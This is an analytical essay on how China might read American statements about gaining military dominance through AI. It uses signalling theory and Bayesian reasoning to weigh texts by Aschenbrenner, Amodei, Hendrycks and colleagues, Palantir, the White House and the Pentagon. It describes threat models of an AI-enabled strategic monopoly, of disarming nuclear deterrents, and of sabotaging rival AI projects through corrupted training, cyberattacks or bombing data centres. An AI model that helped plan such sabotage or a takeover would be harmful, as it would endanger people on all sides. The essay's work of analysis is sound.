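# Which American statements rivals read as signs of intent to gain military dominance through AI

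## What a statement can tell a rival about intent

American company heads, think tanks, congressional commissions and government departments have argued that the United States should lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and some have tied that lead to military superiority. Foreign governments, especially China's, have to decide which of these statements show what the American state intends. Scholars of international politics have studied since the 1960s how one government can judge another's intentions from its words and acts, and economists have built mathematical models of when a statement from an interested party is credible.

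An analyst in Beijing might have three documents that discuss American dominance in AI: an essay by the head of an American AI company, a report by an advisory commission (a body that Congress creates to recommend policy but that cannot make it), and a White House plan. The analyst's superiors already have a view of what Washington wants, and they need to know which document should change that view and by how much.

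Reading too much or too little into a statement can be dangerous. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, examine the claim that sole possession of AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks could give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the power to get its way in every field and to stay in that position indefinitely. They think it far from clear that such an advantage is possible, but they worry that a rival government might believe in it anyway and attack first, accepting some risk of nuclear war, to stop the United States from gaining it. An analyst who mistakes an executive's sales pitch for a national plan strengthens that belief, but dismissing every statement may mean missing a real plan that officials announced openly.

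### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so that the other responds in kind. The American political scientist Robert Jervis set out its logic in a 1978 article. Snyder explains in *Robert Jervis*, a survey of his work, that two states that want nothing beyond what they already have can still end up in an arms race or a war because each fears the other. The dilemma is sharpest when attack has the advantage over defence. It eases when defence is cheaper, and when each side can tell whether the other's weapons are defensive or offensive. Leaders act on what they believe about these conditions, and Jervis argued that they have often been wrong.

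AI makes it hard for a rival to tell one intent from another. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. In her chapter, Sarah Kreps points out that rivals could count missiles, whereas progress in AI depends on datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. She also expects signalling between states to weaken because commercial developers do much of the most advanced work, and their timelines and incentives can differ from their government's. In the same collection, Karl Mueller stresses belief over technical fact, because a state that fears its rival is close to an AI-enabled disarming strike could attack even if no such strike is feasible.

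If capabilities are hard to see, analysts will rely more on statements, which often describe a race. In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, writes that this language encourages policymakers to interpret even defensive or precautionary measures as offensive. A frightened state and an ambitious one would both want to lead in AI, and officials in both would say so. The wish to lead is therefore weak evidence of a wish to dominate. The analyst needs evidence that a state seeking only safety would be unlikely to produce.

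### Signals, indices and cheap talk

Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) sorts such evidence into signals and indices. In Snyder's summary, an actor can easily send signals of its intentions, but indices of its expected behaviour are hard to fake, because they take too many resources or are too much a part of what the actor is. A speech about technological leadership is a signal, while years of spending on a military computing programme, with its staff and buildings, come closer to an index. Governments know that their rivals watch indices, so they try to manipulate those too, which leaves any index open to suspicion.

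Later writers mostly speak of "cheap talk" and "costly signals" instead. They also use "signal" more broadly, for any statement or act that gives evidence of a state's intent, whether intentionally or not. The broader usage suits AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, cautions that not all signals are intentional, and Xiao fears that a foreign government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a coordinated attack.

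Cheap talk is a statement that its speaker loses little by making or abandoning. It can still carry information, and *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) shows when, using the example of a job applicant, Sally. A firm has one demanding job and one undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, but the firm does not. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can believe her. If instead the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability in either case, and the firm will learn nothing from the claim.

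In most real cases, the interests of speaker and listener partly overlap, and how much talk can convey depends on how far they do. Sally may want the firm to think she is a little more able than she is, but not so much that it gives her a job she cannot handle. Farrell and Rabin write her true ability as *t* and the ability she wants the firm to believe she has as *t* + *b*. When *b* is small, she can still convey something rough but true, such as "above average". As *b* grows, her words have to become vaguer to stay believable.

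A company head who writes that America must dominate AI looks much like the Sally who wants the better-paid job. If the claim helps to raise capital or win over lawmakers, the executive has a reason to make it whether or not the government has any such aim. The essay may be weaker evidence than Sally's claim, because Sally knows her own ability and the executive may have no idea what the Pentagon intends. Even a sincere essay could therefore be evidence only of what one company wants.

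Analysts should not ignore talk altogether. Farrell and Rabin concede that ignoring it is always consistent with rationality, because speakers have no reason to be truthful if nobody listens, but they find this absurd as an account of people who share a language. Listeners start from the plain meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They usually then discount the statement, which means giving it less weight as evidence because the speaker has another motive for making it.

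Rivals may have more reason to believe hostile statements between governments than friendly ones. Trager observes in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a threat over one issue can cause a breach in relations across many others. A state that lacks resolve has reason to avoid that risk, so a threat can be informative even though making it does the state no direct harm. The argument depends on a speaker whose words can damage relations between states, so it applies much better to a foreign minister than to a venture capitalist.

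### Costly signals

A costly signal is a statement or act that an actor without the intention it conveys would be reluctant to make, because it uses up resources or makes backing down harder. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides such signals into two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they spend resources up front, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they commit themselves in public, so that audiences at home will punish them if they don't follow through. Money already spent on a laboratory is a sunk cost. A president who promises voters a particular weapon by a particular year has tied his hands, provided the voters care whether he delivers it.

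The political scientist Kai Quek later added two more kinds of cost, and CSET applied all four to AI. Instalment costs fall due later whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign base. Reducible costs are incurred at once, but the state can recover part of them depending on what it does next. For example, a government that builds bomb shelters recovers some of the cost if war comes, because the shelters save lives and limit damage. CSET's examples concern responsible behaviour, such as sustained verification of AI systems or investment in interpretable models. For an analyst looking for signs that a state seeks dominance, the equivalent of an instalment cost would be a military programme whose running costs Congress must fund every year.

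Patell and Guest are rather pessimistic about using these devices in the other direction, to convince China that the United States would not misuse a decisive advantage. Sunk costs signal restraint only if a restrained state would give up more to send the signal than an aggressive one would. Yet the aggressive state has more to gain from avoiding a preventive war now, because it plans to exploit its advantage later. It will give up whatever the restrained state does, so Beijing learns nothing. Public promises are also weak signals, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking his word to an adversary, and a country that had outgrown its rivals would have less to fear from their anger. Intentions can also change along with power or personnel, so even an honest promise may be a poor guide to what the country will intend later.

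Private diplomatic assurances are the weakest evidence of intent. Patell and Guest call them a standard example of cheap talk, which they consider noisy evidence but not worthless. An aggressive American government and a restrained one would both offer such assurances, but the aggressive one is more likely to fund an offensive programme. An official's reassuring statement therefore does not cancel out a threatening one from the same official.

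### One text, several audiences

Much of the talk about AI dominance is addressed to more than one audience. A company head's essay may be aimed at investors, engineers the company hopes to recruit and members of Congress, and officials in Beijing read it too. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) models how having two audiences affects a speaker's credibility. The speaker knows which of two things is true and talks to two listeners, who each then act on what they believe. A public statement can be credible only if, whichever thing is true, honesty leaves the speaker no worse off than lying, counting the effects of both listeners' actions together.

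An extra audience can make a statement more or less informative. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that speaks to investors and to a rival thinking of entering its business. If the firm spoke only to the rival, it would always discourage entry, so the rival could not trust it. If the firm cares more about its standing with investors, their presence keeps it honest and the rival learns something. If it cares more about keeping the rival out, the investors lose information they could have had in a private meeting. A speaker who is tempted to lie to two listeners in opposite directions can also end up telling both the truth.

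This can be applied to AI with invented numbers. Suppose that Washington either seeks dominance or does not, and make the generous assumption that an executive knows which. Investors reward talk of dominance, so honesty with them is worth +5 to the executive if Washington does seek it and −5 if it does not. Chinese alarm is only a minor problem for the company, so honesty with Beijing is worth −1 in the first case and +1 in the second. Honesty with both audiences at once is therefore worth +4 in the first case and −4 in the second. The executive will say that Washington seeks dominance in either case, so Beijing should learn nothing from the statement.

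A senior official in the same position faces the same +5 and −5 at home, but also has to deal with Chinese countermeasures, and needless ones are the worst kind. Honesty towards Beijing is therefore worth −4 if Washington seeks dominance and +6 if it does not. The total is +1 either way, so the official benefits from being honest in both situations. The official and the executive could use identical words. An official who cared only about the next election would have the same incentives as the executive.

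### Four tests

An analyst can apply these ideas by checking four things, starting with the speaker's authority over budgets and forces. Someone who can move money or troops knows more about the state's intentions and can also carry them out. One objection is that companies may be less separate from the state than they appear. Patell and Guest quote research which found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, which built the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. Such a belief can drive Chinese policy whether or not it is correct.

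The analyst should next consider the statement's audience, especially the one that matters most to the speaker, and then ask what the speaker gave up by making the statement and would lose by dropping it. An executive can stop using the word "dominance" next quarter and lose very little, but a president who has built a campaign on it would lose more.

The last test is whether acts corroborate the statement. Budgets, contracts, deployments and orders to agencies all count as evidence, but the analyst should be strict about what each one corroborates. In 2025 the US Defense Department made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million, which Patell and Guest cite as evidence that the government wants AI for military use. The awards support that claim, but they do not show that the department has adopted the geopolitical views of the companies' founders.

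| Test | Company head's essay | Advisory commission's report | White House plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over budgets and forces | None | None, though Congress may act on its advice | Can direct agencies, but needs Congress for new money |
| Likely main audience | Investors, recruits, lawmakers | Members of Congress | Agencies, industry, voters, foreign governments |
| Cost of making or dropping it | Low | Low | Moderate, and higher once the president has campaigned on it |
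| Acts that would corroborate it | A government programme with the same aim | A law or appropriation that follows the advice | Funded programmes, deployments, binding orders |

### A worked example

Bayes' rule turns these judgements into an estimate of how much a piece of evidence should change a rival's view. The odds that a state seeks dominance, after seeing the evidence, equal the odds before seeing it multiplied by a ratio. That ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the state seeks dominance, divided by the probability of seeing it if the state does not. All the figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

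The analyst starts with a 50% probability that the American state seeks dominance. Executives have their own reasons to write essays like the one the analyst is reading, so the analyst might judge such an essay 60% likely to appear if the state seeks dominance and 50% likely if it does not. The ratio of these likelihoods is 1.2, which moves the odds from 1 to 1.2 and the probability from 50% to about 55%. A funded official programme aimed at military superiority is stronger evidence. If it is 80% likely when the state seeks dominance and 20% likely when it does not, the ratio is 4 and the probability rises from 50% to 80%. That ratio applies to a White House plan only when money and orders follow, and should be lower for the text alone.

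The absence of a programme or an essay is also evidence. If the analyst looks for the programme and can be sure there is none, the ratio is 20 to 80 and the probability of intent falls to 20%. If no executive had written an essay, the probability would fall only to about 44%.

Now suppose ten essays arrive. An analyst who multiplies their ratios of 1.2 together gets odds of about 6.2 to 1, or a probability of about 86%. This gives ten opinion pieces more weight than a funded military programme, so something has gone wrong. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if, given what the state intends, the chance of seeing each essay does not depend on the others. Essays from one circle fail that condition badly, because their writers may share investors and advisers, read one another's drafts and answer one another's posts.

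The correct ratio for the second essay compares how likely it was, once the first had appeared, if Washington seeks dominance and if it does not. If a fashionable essay draws nine imitations, each with 90% probability whatever Washington intends, each imitation has a ratio of 90 to 90, or 1. The ten essays together then move the analyst to 55%, the same as the first alone. If each imitation is slightly more likely when Washington does seek dominance, say 92% against 90%, the ten together move the analyst to about 59%.

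An analyst should count the separate circles of writers rather than the number of essays, and find out who wrote first and who was repeating whom. The same applies to official texts. When six agencies copy a phrase from one White House plan, the copies add almost no evidence of intent beyond the plan itself, whereas an appropriation by Congress is further evidence because different people made that decision separately.

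| Starting probability | After one essay | After a funded programme | After ten essays wrongly treated as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 50% | 61% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% | 86% |
| 80% | 83% | 94% | 96% |

The table also shows that a trusting analyst and a suspicious one can agree on every ratio and still reach very different conclusions, because they start from different assumptions. They probably will not agree on the ratios either. According to Snyder, Jervis found that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, overestimate how far an opponent intends the harm it does, and underestimate how far the opponent is reacting to them. A suspicious analyst may therefore give the essay a ratio of 2 or 3 without noticing the bias. Writing the ratios down before the documents arrive offers some protection.

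### The foreign readers, by authority

The American side can learn how China reads these texts only from what people in China say about them, and some of those people speak for the state more than others. The order below runs from most to least authoritative. It is a working judgement, and a poor guide to how candid each source is. A spokesperson's reply has several audiences, and the four tests apply to it as they do to an American essay.

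1. Ministry spokespeople come first. They state the government's position, usually in brief and cautious language, and foreign governments can hold Beijing to what they say.
2. The party and military press follows, with *People's Daily* and *PLA Daily* as the leading titles. An editorial there carries institutional weight. A signed article by a single officer carries less, and may be part of an internal argument over doctrine or money.
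3. Scholars at state-linked universities and institutes, such as Xiao at Tsinghua, can write at greater length and explain their reasoning. Some advise officials. Their English-language work is partly addressed to Americans, so it is also diplomacy of a kind.
4. Commercial technology media report American statements quickly and in bulk. Their editors need readers, and a dramatic quotation from a famous founder serves that need whether or not anyone in government cares about it.
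5. Social media users have no authority at all. Their posts can show which American phrases have caught on with the Chinese public, after censors have removed what they object to, and a thousand reposts of one translated essay are still one essay.

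## What company heads, think tanks and the White House have said

Americans who write about AI and national power often conflate three claims. The first is that the United States should lead the AI industry, with the best models, the most chips and the most customers. The second is that AI should give the country military superiority, meaning forces that would beat any rival's in a conventional war. The third and most extreme is that AI could let the country destroy a nuclear rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack.

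Industrial leadership doesn't bring military superiority by itself. A country's companies could sell the world's best chatbots while its army was slow to adopt them. Superiority in conventional war also doesn't give a country the power to disarm its rivals. The United States has had the world's strongest conventional forces for decades, while Russia and China have kept nuclear missiles that can reach American cities.

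Disarming a nuclear power requires near-perfect success. Suppose a rival has 200 missiles with one warhead each, and a surprise American attack destroys 95% of them, leaving ten. If American defences have a 90% chance of stopping each remaining missile, independently of the others, the chance of stopping all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The United States would still probably lose a city.

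*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes much the same distinction between superiority and disarmament. It uses "subnuclear dominance" for an advantage that would let a state subdue its adversaries without disrupting nuclear deterrence, and "strategic monopoly" for one that would upend the nuclear balance and leave rivals subject to that state's will.

A forecast that AI will be able to find submarines is a claim about the technology. It becomes evidence of American intent only when someone with authority adopts that capability as a goal.

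### Aschenbrenner on disarming a nuclear rival

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the boldest version of the disarming claim in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to a course page at Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised security concerns, and he later founded an AI investment fund that manages more than $1.5 billion. He wrote partly for AI researchers in San Francisco, whom he accuses of ignoring national security, and partly for a government he thought was moving too slowly.

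Aschenbrenner argues that a country with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field, could run the equivalent of billions of scientists and engineers day and night. If they worked on weapons, they might make a century of military progress in less than a decade, and automated factories could build the new weapons in enormous quantities. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as great a military advantage as the technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in 1991.

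Aschenbrenner's argument relies heavily on a comparison with the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But he puts the coalition 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, including sensors, guided munitions and stealth. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

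He then argues that superintelligence would probably give its owner enough of an advantage to destroy an adversary's nuclear deterrent pre-emptively. Better sensors could find the quietest submarines and mobile missile launchers. Swarms of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage the nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. He also mentions switching off the weapons remotely. He thinks a lead of a few months might suffice if AI improved itself fast enough.

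The Gulf War supports only part of Aschenbrenner's argument. It is good evidence of what a technological lead can do to a large conventional army, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons. His claim about nuclear weapons rests on a list of devices that nobody has built. He concedes that scientific limits and practical obstacles could slow progress, though he doubts they would save a military without superintelligence. He doesn't address the chance that a few missiles would get through. An American president would have to risk several cities by relying on systems never tested in a nuclear war.

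He also stops short of proposing a disarming strike. He wants the AI companies to secure their secrets and build their computing clusters in the United States, and he says they have a duty to work with the military and the intelligence agencies. Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would have it offer China a deal. China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous technology in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in its affairs.

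If Aschenbrenner is right, the state giving Beijing that guarantee could destroy Beijing's deterrent at will. Patell and Guest's doubts about promises of restraint apply fully here. Aschenbrenner himself expects the period before any deal to be very dangerous, with strong incentives for each side to strike first.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, is mostly about the good that AI could do in areas such as medicine and economic development. In only a few paragraphs, he makes a military argument for an "entente strategy", a name he takes from a then forthcoming paper by RAND, an American think tank. Under this strategy, a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making equipment.

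The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick, and would offer a share of AI's benefits, the carrot, to countries that support it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off accepting the same offer than fighting a superior foe.

Amodei's claim is about military superiority, and he makes no argument in the essay about defeating nuclear deterrents. The superiority would belong to a coalition rather than to the United States alone, and he says the lead might be temporary. But he hopes democracies could make it last, in an "eternal 1991" where they keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. He calls all this his current guess.

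In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that the strategy would harm American security, whatever one thinks of its ethics. He reports that some people in American and allied circles privately call it "hegemony" or "crush China". Second-hand reports of private remarks are weak evidence of anyone's intentions, but they show how easily an opponent can restate the plan in harsher words.

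In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei asks readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of AI systems that each outperform a Nobel laureate in most fields. If one country's military controlled these systems and others had nothing comparable, he expects that a war would resemble one between humans and mice. He isn't confident that the weaker side could fall back on its nuclear weapons, because powerful AI might find and strike submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He accepts that none of this may be feasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to count on that.

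Amodei describes methods that overlap with Aschenbrenner's, but he presents them as a danger to democracies if an autocracy develops them first. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors to worry about and democracies that are competitive in AI second, because they could use the technology against their own citizens.

Amodei wants the United States and its allies to gain predominance in powerful AI, to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily, and to contain them. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to disrupt autocracies from the inside. A coalition that achieved this would presumably also be able to find submarines, the capability he fears in Chinese hands. He never says the coalition should use that capability against a nuclear deterrent.

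He does want limits on how democracies use AI. He rules out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home, and he urges great caution over fully autonomous weapons. Most of these limits protect citizens from their own government. The main exception is his suggestion that some offensive uses of fully autonomous weapons should count as crimes against humanity, though he doesn't specify which.

Neither essay commits the American government to anything, although Anthropic does business with it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that some critics accuse the company of stoking fears to limit competition, while others point to its Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, which makes data software for the military and other government agencies. The contract does not mean the government endorses Amodei's strategy. He complains that American policymakers have largely rejected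 the chip controls and regulation he has lobbied for, so his essays are weak evidence of what the government wants.

### The case against a bid for monopoly

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Schmidt used to run Google and had chaired a congressional commission on AI, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers and the military. None of them held public office at the time. They accept that AI might one day make it possible to disarm a nuclear rival, but they argue that a government that pursued this ability would bring on a disaster.

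Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state would feel threatened if it saw a rival racing towards a strategic monopoly through AI. If the project worked, the state would be at its rival's mercy, and if the rival lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so it would try to stop the project. It could start by spying and then secretly corrupt the AI's training. If that failed, it could attack the cooling systems and power plants, and eventually it might bomb the data centres.

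*Superintelligence Strategy* calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. It argues that MAIM already describes the position of the United States and China. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments spell out in advance how they would escalate, place data centres far from cities, and let each other inspect AI projects.

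Hendrycks and colleagues particularly oppose the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's suggestion of a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, modelled on the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. They picture a compound in the American desert, full of AI chips and top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. Satellites could easily spot it, and missiles could reach it.

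"Superintelligence Strategy" maps the possible results of an American project to build superintelligence in a decision tree, and the typical result is extreme escalation. In one branch, the project escapes sabotage, outpaces China and keeps its AI under control, but never produces a superweapon. The balance of power hardly changes, yet Beijing still condemns the attempt as a bid for monopoly, so the attempt does damage even though it fails.

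MAIM depends on sabotage remaining fairly easy. A rival has to find the project, judge how far it has got and be confident that an attack won't start a larger war. Kreps points out that AI progress is hard to observe from outside, which makes the first two harder. The proposed inspections would help with both, but governments would have to agree to them while deeply distrusting each other.

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI in weapons and command systems, and they want the United States to make its own advanced chips and drones, so their paper is not an argument for military restraint in general. It also recommends that states get better at cyberattacks on other countries' AI projects, so that they don't have to resort to bombing. A foreign analyst who took the paper for a statement of American intent could cite it as evidence of caution or of planned sabotage.

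### A defence company's view

In their 2025 book, *The Technological Republic*, Palantir head Alexander Karp and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska criticise Silicon Valley for putting its best engineers to work on consumer apps, and argue that engineers have a duty to help defend their country. They also argue that an age of deterrence built on AI is replacing the atomic age. They call for a new Manhattan Project to keep the most advanced battlefield AI, including targeting systems and drone swarms, under the exclusive control of the United States and its allies.

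Exclusive control of the best battlefield AI would give a country military superiority but not the power to disarm its rivals, because a country can deter others with AI weapons and still be unable to destroy their nuclear forces. Palantir would also profit from the programme its head recommends. The Pentagon is already a customer, so the book describes some products the American military buys and others that Karp and Zamiska only hope for.

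### The AI Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) begins with a quotation from President Trump, who calls achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Three senior officials wrote the introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, then both secretary of state and acting national security adviser. They write that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and reap economic and military benefits.

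In this account, a country gains military power by leading the industry. The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* has almost the same sentence, but with "security" in place of "military". Someone may have softened the word for the public, or an editor may have preferred "security", and the text alone doesn't show which.

Most of the plan concerns regulation, data centres, chips, exports and jobs. Its strongest military language is in the passage on the Defense Department. That passage, quoted by the government technology news site MeriTalk, calls for the armed forces to adopt AI "aggressively" so that the United States can maintain its "global military preeminence". The word "maintain" implies that the officials think the country already holds this position.

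Breaking Defense counted 19 recommendations in Trump's AI Action Plan that involve the Pentagon (*How the Pentagon plays into Trump's sprawling artificial intelligence 'Action Plan'*). That is roughly a fifth of the plan's recommendations, which number more than 90 according to the Wikipedia article *AI Action Plan*. One of the 19 is for an "AI and Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground", DefenseScoop reported in *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led 'proving ground' in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025).

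The White House also recommends high-security data centres for the military and the intelligence agencies. It wants the Pentagon to regularly compare how far the US security establishment and those of its competitors and adversaries have adopted AI. It also wants agencies to collect and share more intelligence on advanced AI projects abroad. A government would need such intelligence both to avoid being surprised and to choose targets for sabotage.

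The plan contains no claim about defeating nuclear deterrents and describes its contents as policy recommendations. Agencies still needed orders and money to carry out many of them. Trump signed three executive orders on the day of the launch, which covered exports of American AI, permits for data centres and "woke AI" in the federal government, and none was about weapons.

Trump signed the executive orders on AI at a summit called "Winning the AI Race". It was hosted by the All-In podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and the Hill and Valley Forum, which brings technology investors together with members of Congress. So investors and founders were a main audience for officials' language of dominance. In the White House (2025) announcement, Rubio said that America must remain "the dominant force" in AI, for its prosperity as well as its national security.

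### The Genesis Mission and the Pentagon's strategy

In November 2025 Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. In the order, he compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project and describes a race for global technology dominance. The work is mostly civilian. The order directs the Department of Energy to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train AI models and apply the models to problems in fields such as energy, biotechnology and semiconductors.

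National security is one of the order's stated aims, and the department also maintains the country's nuclear warheads, so the same computers could be used for military research. But Trump makes no claim in the order about military superiority or disarming anyone. The order sets deadlines for the department, which makes it firmer than the Action Plan's recommendations, although the department can spend only what Congress appropriates.

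American texts use "Manhattan Project" for at least three different proposals. Hendrycks and colleagues use the phrase for a superintelligence programme that they oppose, Karp and Zamiska for battlefield AI that they want, and Trump for a scientific computing programme, the only one of the three backed by a presidential order.

Two months later, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the plainest official claim to military superiority. He issued the AI Acceleration Strategy in a memo and presented it in a speech at a SpaceX site in Texas on 12 January 2026, which Machi (2026) covered in *Pentagon Reveals New AI 'Acceleration' Strategy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy* quotes him promising to "ensure we lead in military AI" and to make the department "AI-first". The department can lead only by staying ahead of others.

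CDO Magazine (2026) reports that the department calls its approach "wartime" and that the strategy aims for better decisions on the battlefield, faster action on intelligence and modern internal systems for more than three million personnel. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth also named Cameron Stanley as the new head of the department's AI office. According to GovWin's *A Wartime Approach to AI*, the "SWAT team" can waive any requirement that slows the adoption of AI, except those set by law.

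Hegseth can waive internal rules, an authority that none of the essayists has. As far as the public material shows, he is using it to get existing kinds of AI into the forces quickly. Faster battlefield decisions could help win a conventional war, but they would do little to find every submarine and mobile launcher that a nuclear rival has.

A government that planned to disarm Russia or China would be unlikely to announce it in a public strategy, so the fact that the official texts don't mention such a plan is only weak evidence that none exists. But an analyst who believes there is one has to cite evidence other than these documents.

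### Which texts make which claim

Nearly all of these texts argue for American or allied leadership in AI. Aschenbrenner, Amodei, Karp and Zamiska, the Action Plan and the Pentagon's strategy all state military superiority as an aim. Only three of the texts, all by private citizens, discuss how AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent. Officials who can give orders have claimed much less in public. Of the three, Aschenbrenner treats defeating a deterrent as part of what the winner of the AI race gets, Amodei fears that an autocracy will do it, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn governments not to try.

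| Text | Speaker | Main audience | Strongest military claim | Money or orders attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* (2024) | Former OpenAI researcher, later an investor | AI researchers, US government | Superintelligence could probably destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent | None |
| *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) | Head of Anthropic | General readers, policymakers | Democracies should use AI to gain military superiority | None |
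| *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) | Head of Anthropic | General readers, policymakers | Democracies should outclass autocracies; nuclear deterrents may fail against powerful AI | None for the strategy; Anthropic has a Pentagon contract |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) | Safety researcher and two technology executives | National security officials | A strategic monopoly may be possible, but rivals would sabotage the attempt | None |
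| *The Technological Republic* (2025) | Head of Palantir and a colleague | Engineers, general readers | The US and its allies should have exclusive control of the best battlefield AI | None for the proposal; Palantir sells to the military |
| *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) | White House | Agencies, industry, investors | The US should maintain global military pre-eminence | Recommendations; three executive orders the same day, none on weapons |
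| Genesis Mission order (2025) | President Trump | Department of Energy, laboratories, industry | National security is one of several aims | Binding order with deadlines; money depends on Congress |
| AI Acceleration Strategy (2026) | Defense Secretary Hegseth | Defense Department, contractors | The US must lead in military AI | Binding within the department; a team with power to waive internal rules |

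## The view that rivals discount company rhetoric as salesmanship

Most of the boldest claims about AI and military power come from people who run or invest in technology companies and have something to sell. A foreign analyst might therefore treat their essays as advertising. The companies would publish much the same thing whatever the American government wanted, so an analyst trying to work out what the government wants could ignore the essays and miss very little.

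### What the companies gain

AI companies spend heavily for years before they make a profit, so they need investors who expect an enormous return. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui apply this reasoning to Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. They argue that his warnings of catastrophe help Anthropic as it prepares to go public, because the warnings turn its reputation for safety into an asset that investors can price.

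The government is also a customer of AI companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a message that Alexandr Wang addressed to Trump when he returned to office: "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." The message linked to a letter with a five-point plan. Wang's company, Scale AI, worked for the military, so he had a stake in how the government competed in AI.

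Companies can also cite China as a reason not to regulate AI. In an essay opposing AI safety rules, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk of AI. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of a Chinese AGI to resist oversight.

Amodei wants more regulation, including mandatory tests for the most powerful models. Yao and Guo point out that this would also benefit Anthropic, since it already pays for such testing and smaller competitors would struggle to afford it. Amodei and Andreessen both invoke the Chinese threat, but to support opposite policies. Beijing can therefore infer little from mentions of the threat alone about which policy Washington will choose.

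### Replies to Amodei's DeepSeek essay

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones in some respects and cost less. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release did not mean American limits on chip exports to China had failed. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, the world would be "bipolar", and China might take the lead by putting more talent and money into military uses. If it couldn't, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and this "unipolar" world might last because AI can help to build better AI.

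In a footnote, Amodei writes that he wants to stop China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine. But he clearly prefers the world in which the United States and its allies take a "commanding and long-lasting lead", and a Chinese reader could reasonably ask how they would use that lead.

In Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a policy specialist collected reactions from fellow members of several chat groups for Chinese AI engineers and investors. Many thought Amodei was partly right but had left out inconvenient facts. One member told him that blowing out someone else's candle wouldn't make his own any brighter. Another, an engineer, observed that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Wang and Amodei were all calling for restrictions on China's AI industry.

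Four competitors who ask for the same protection may well be looking after their profits, but they might also all sincerely fear China. Their agreement fits either explanation. The engineer complained that they had stopped caring about technology and were picking political sides, which is a different charge from salesmanship.

The reply that members of these groups shared most widely was a long rebuttal by another engineer, who hardly mentioned Amodei's motives. He argued that export controls could delay Chinese companies but couldn't decide the race, because AI spreads through published research and open-source code. He thought AI was more like energy or cloud computing than nuclear weapons, and that no country would monopolise it. He disputed whether Amodei's plan would work but left open whether Washington wanted a monopoly.

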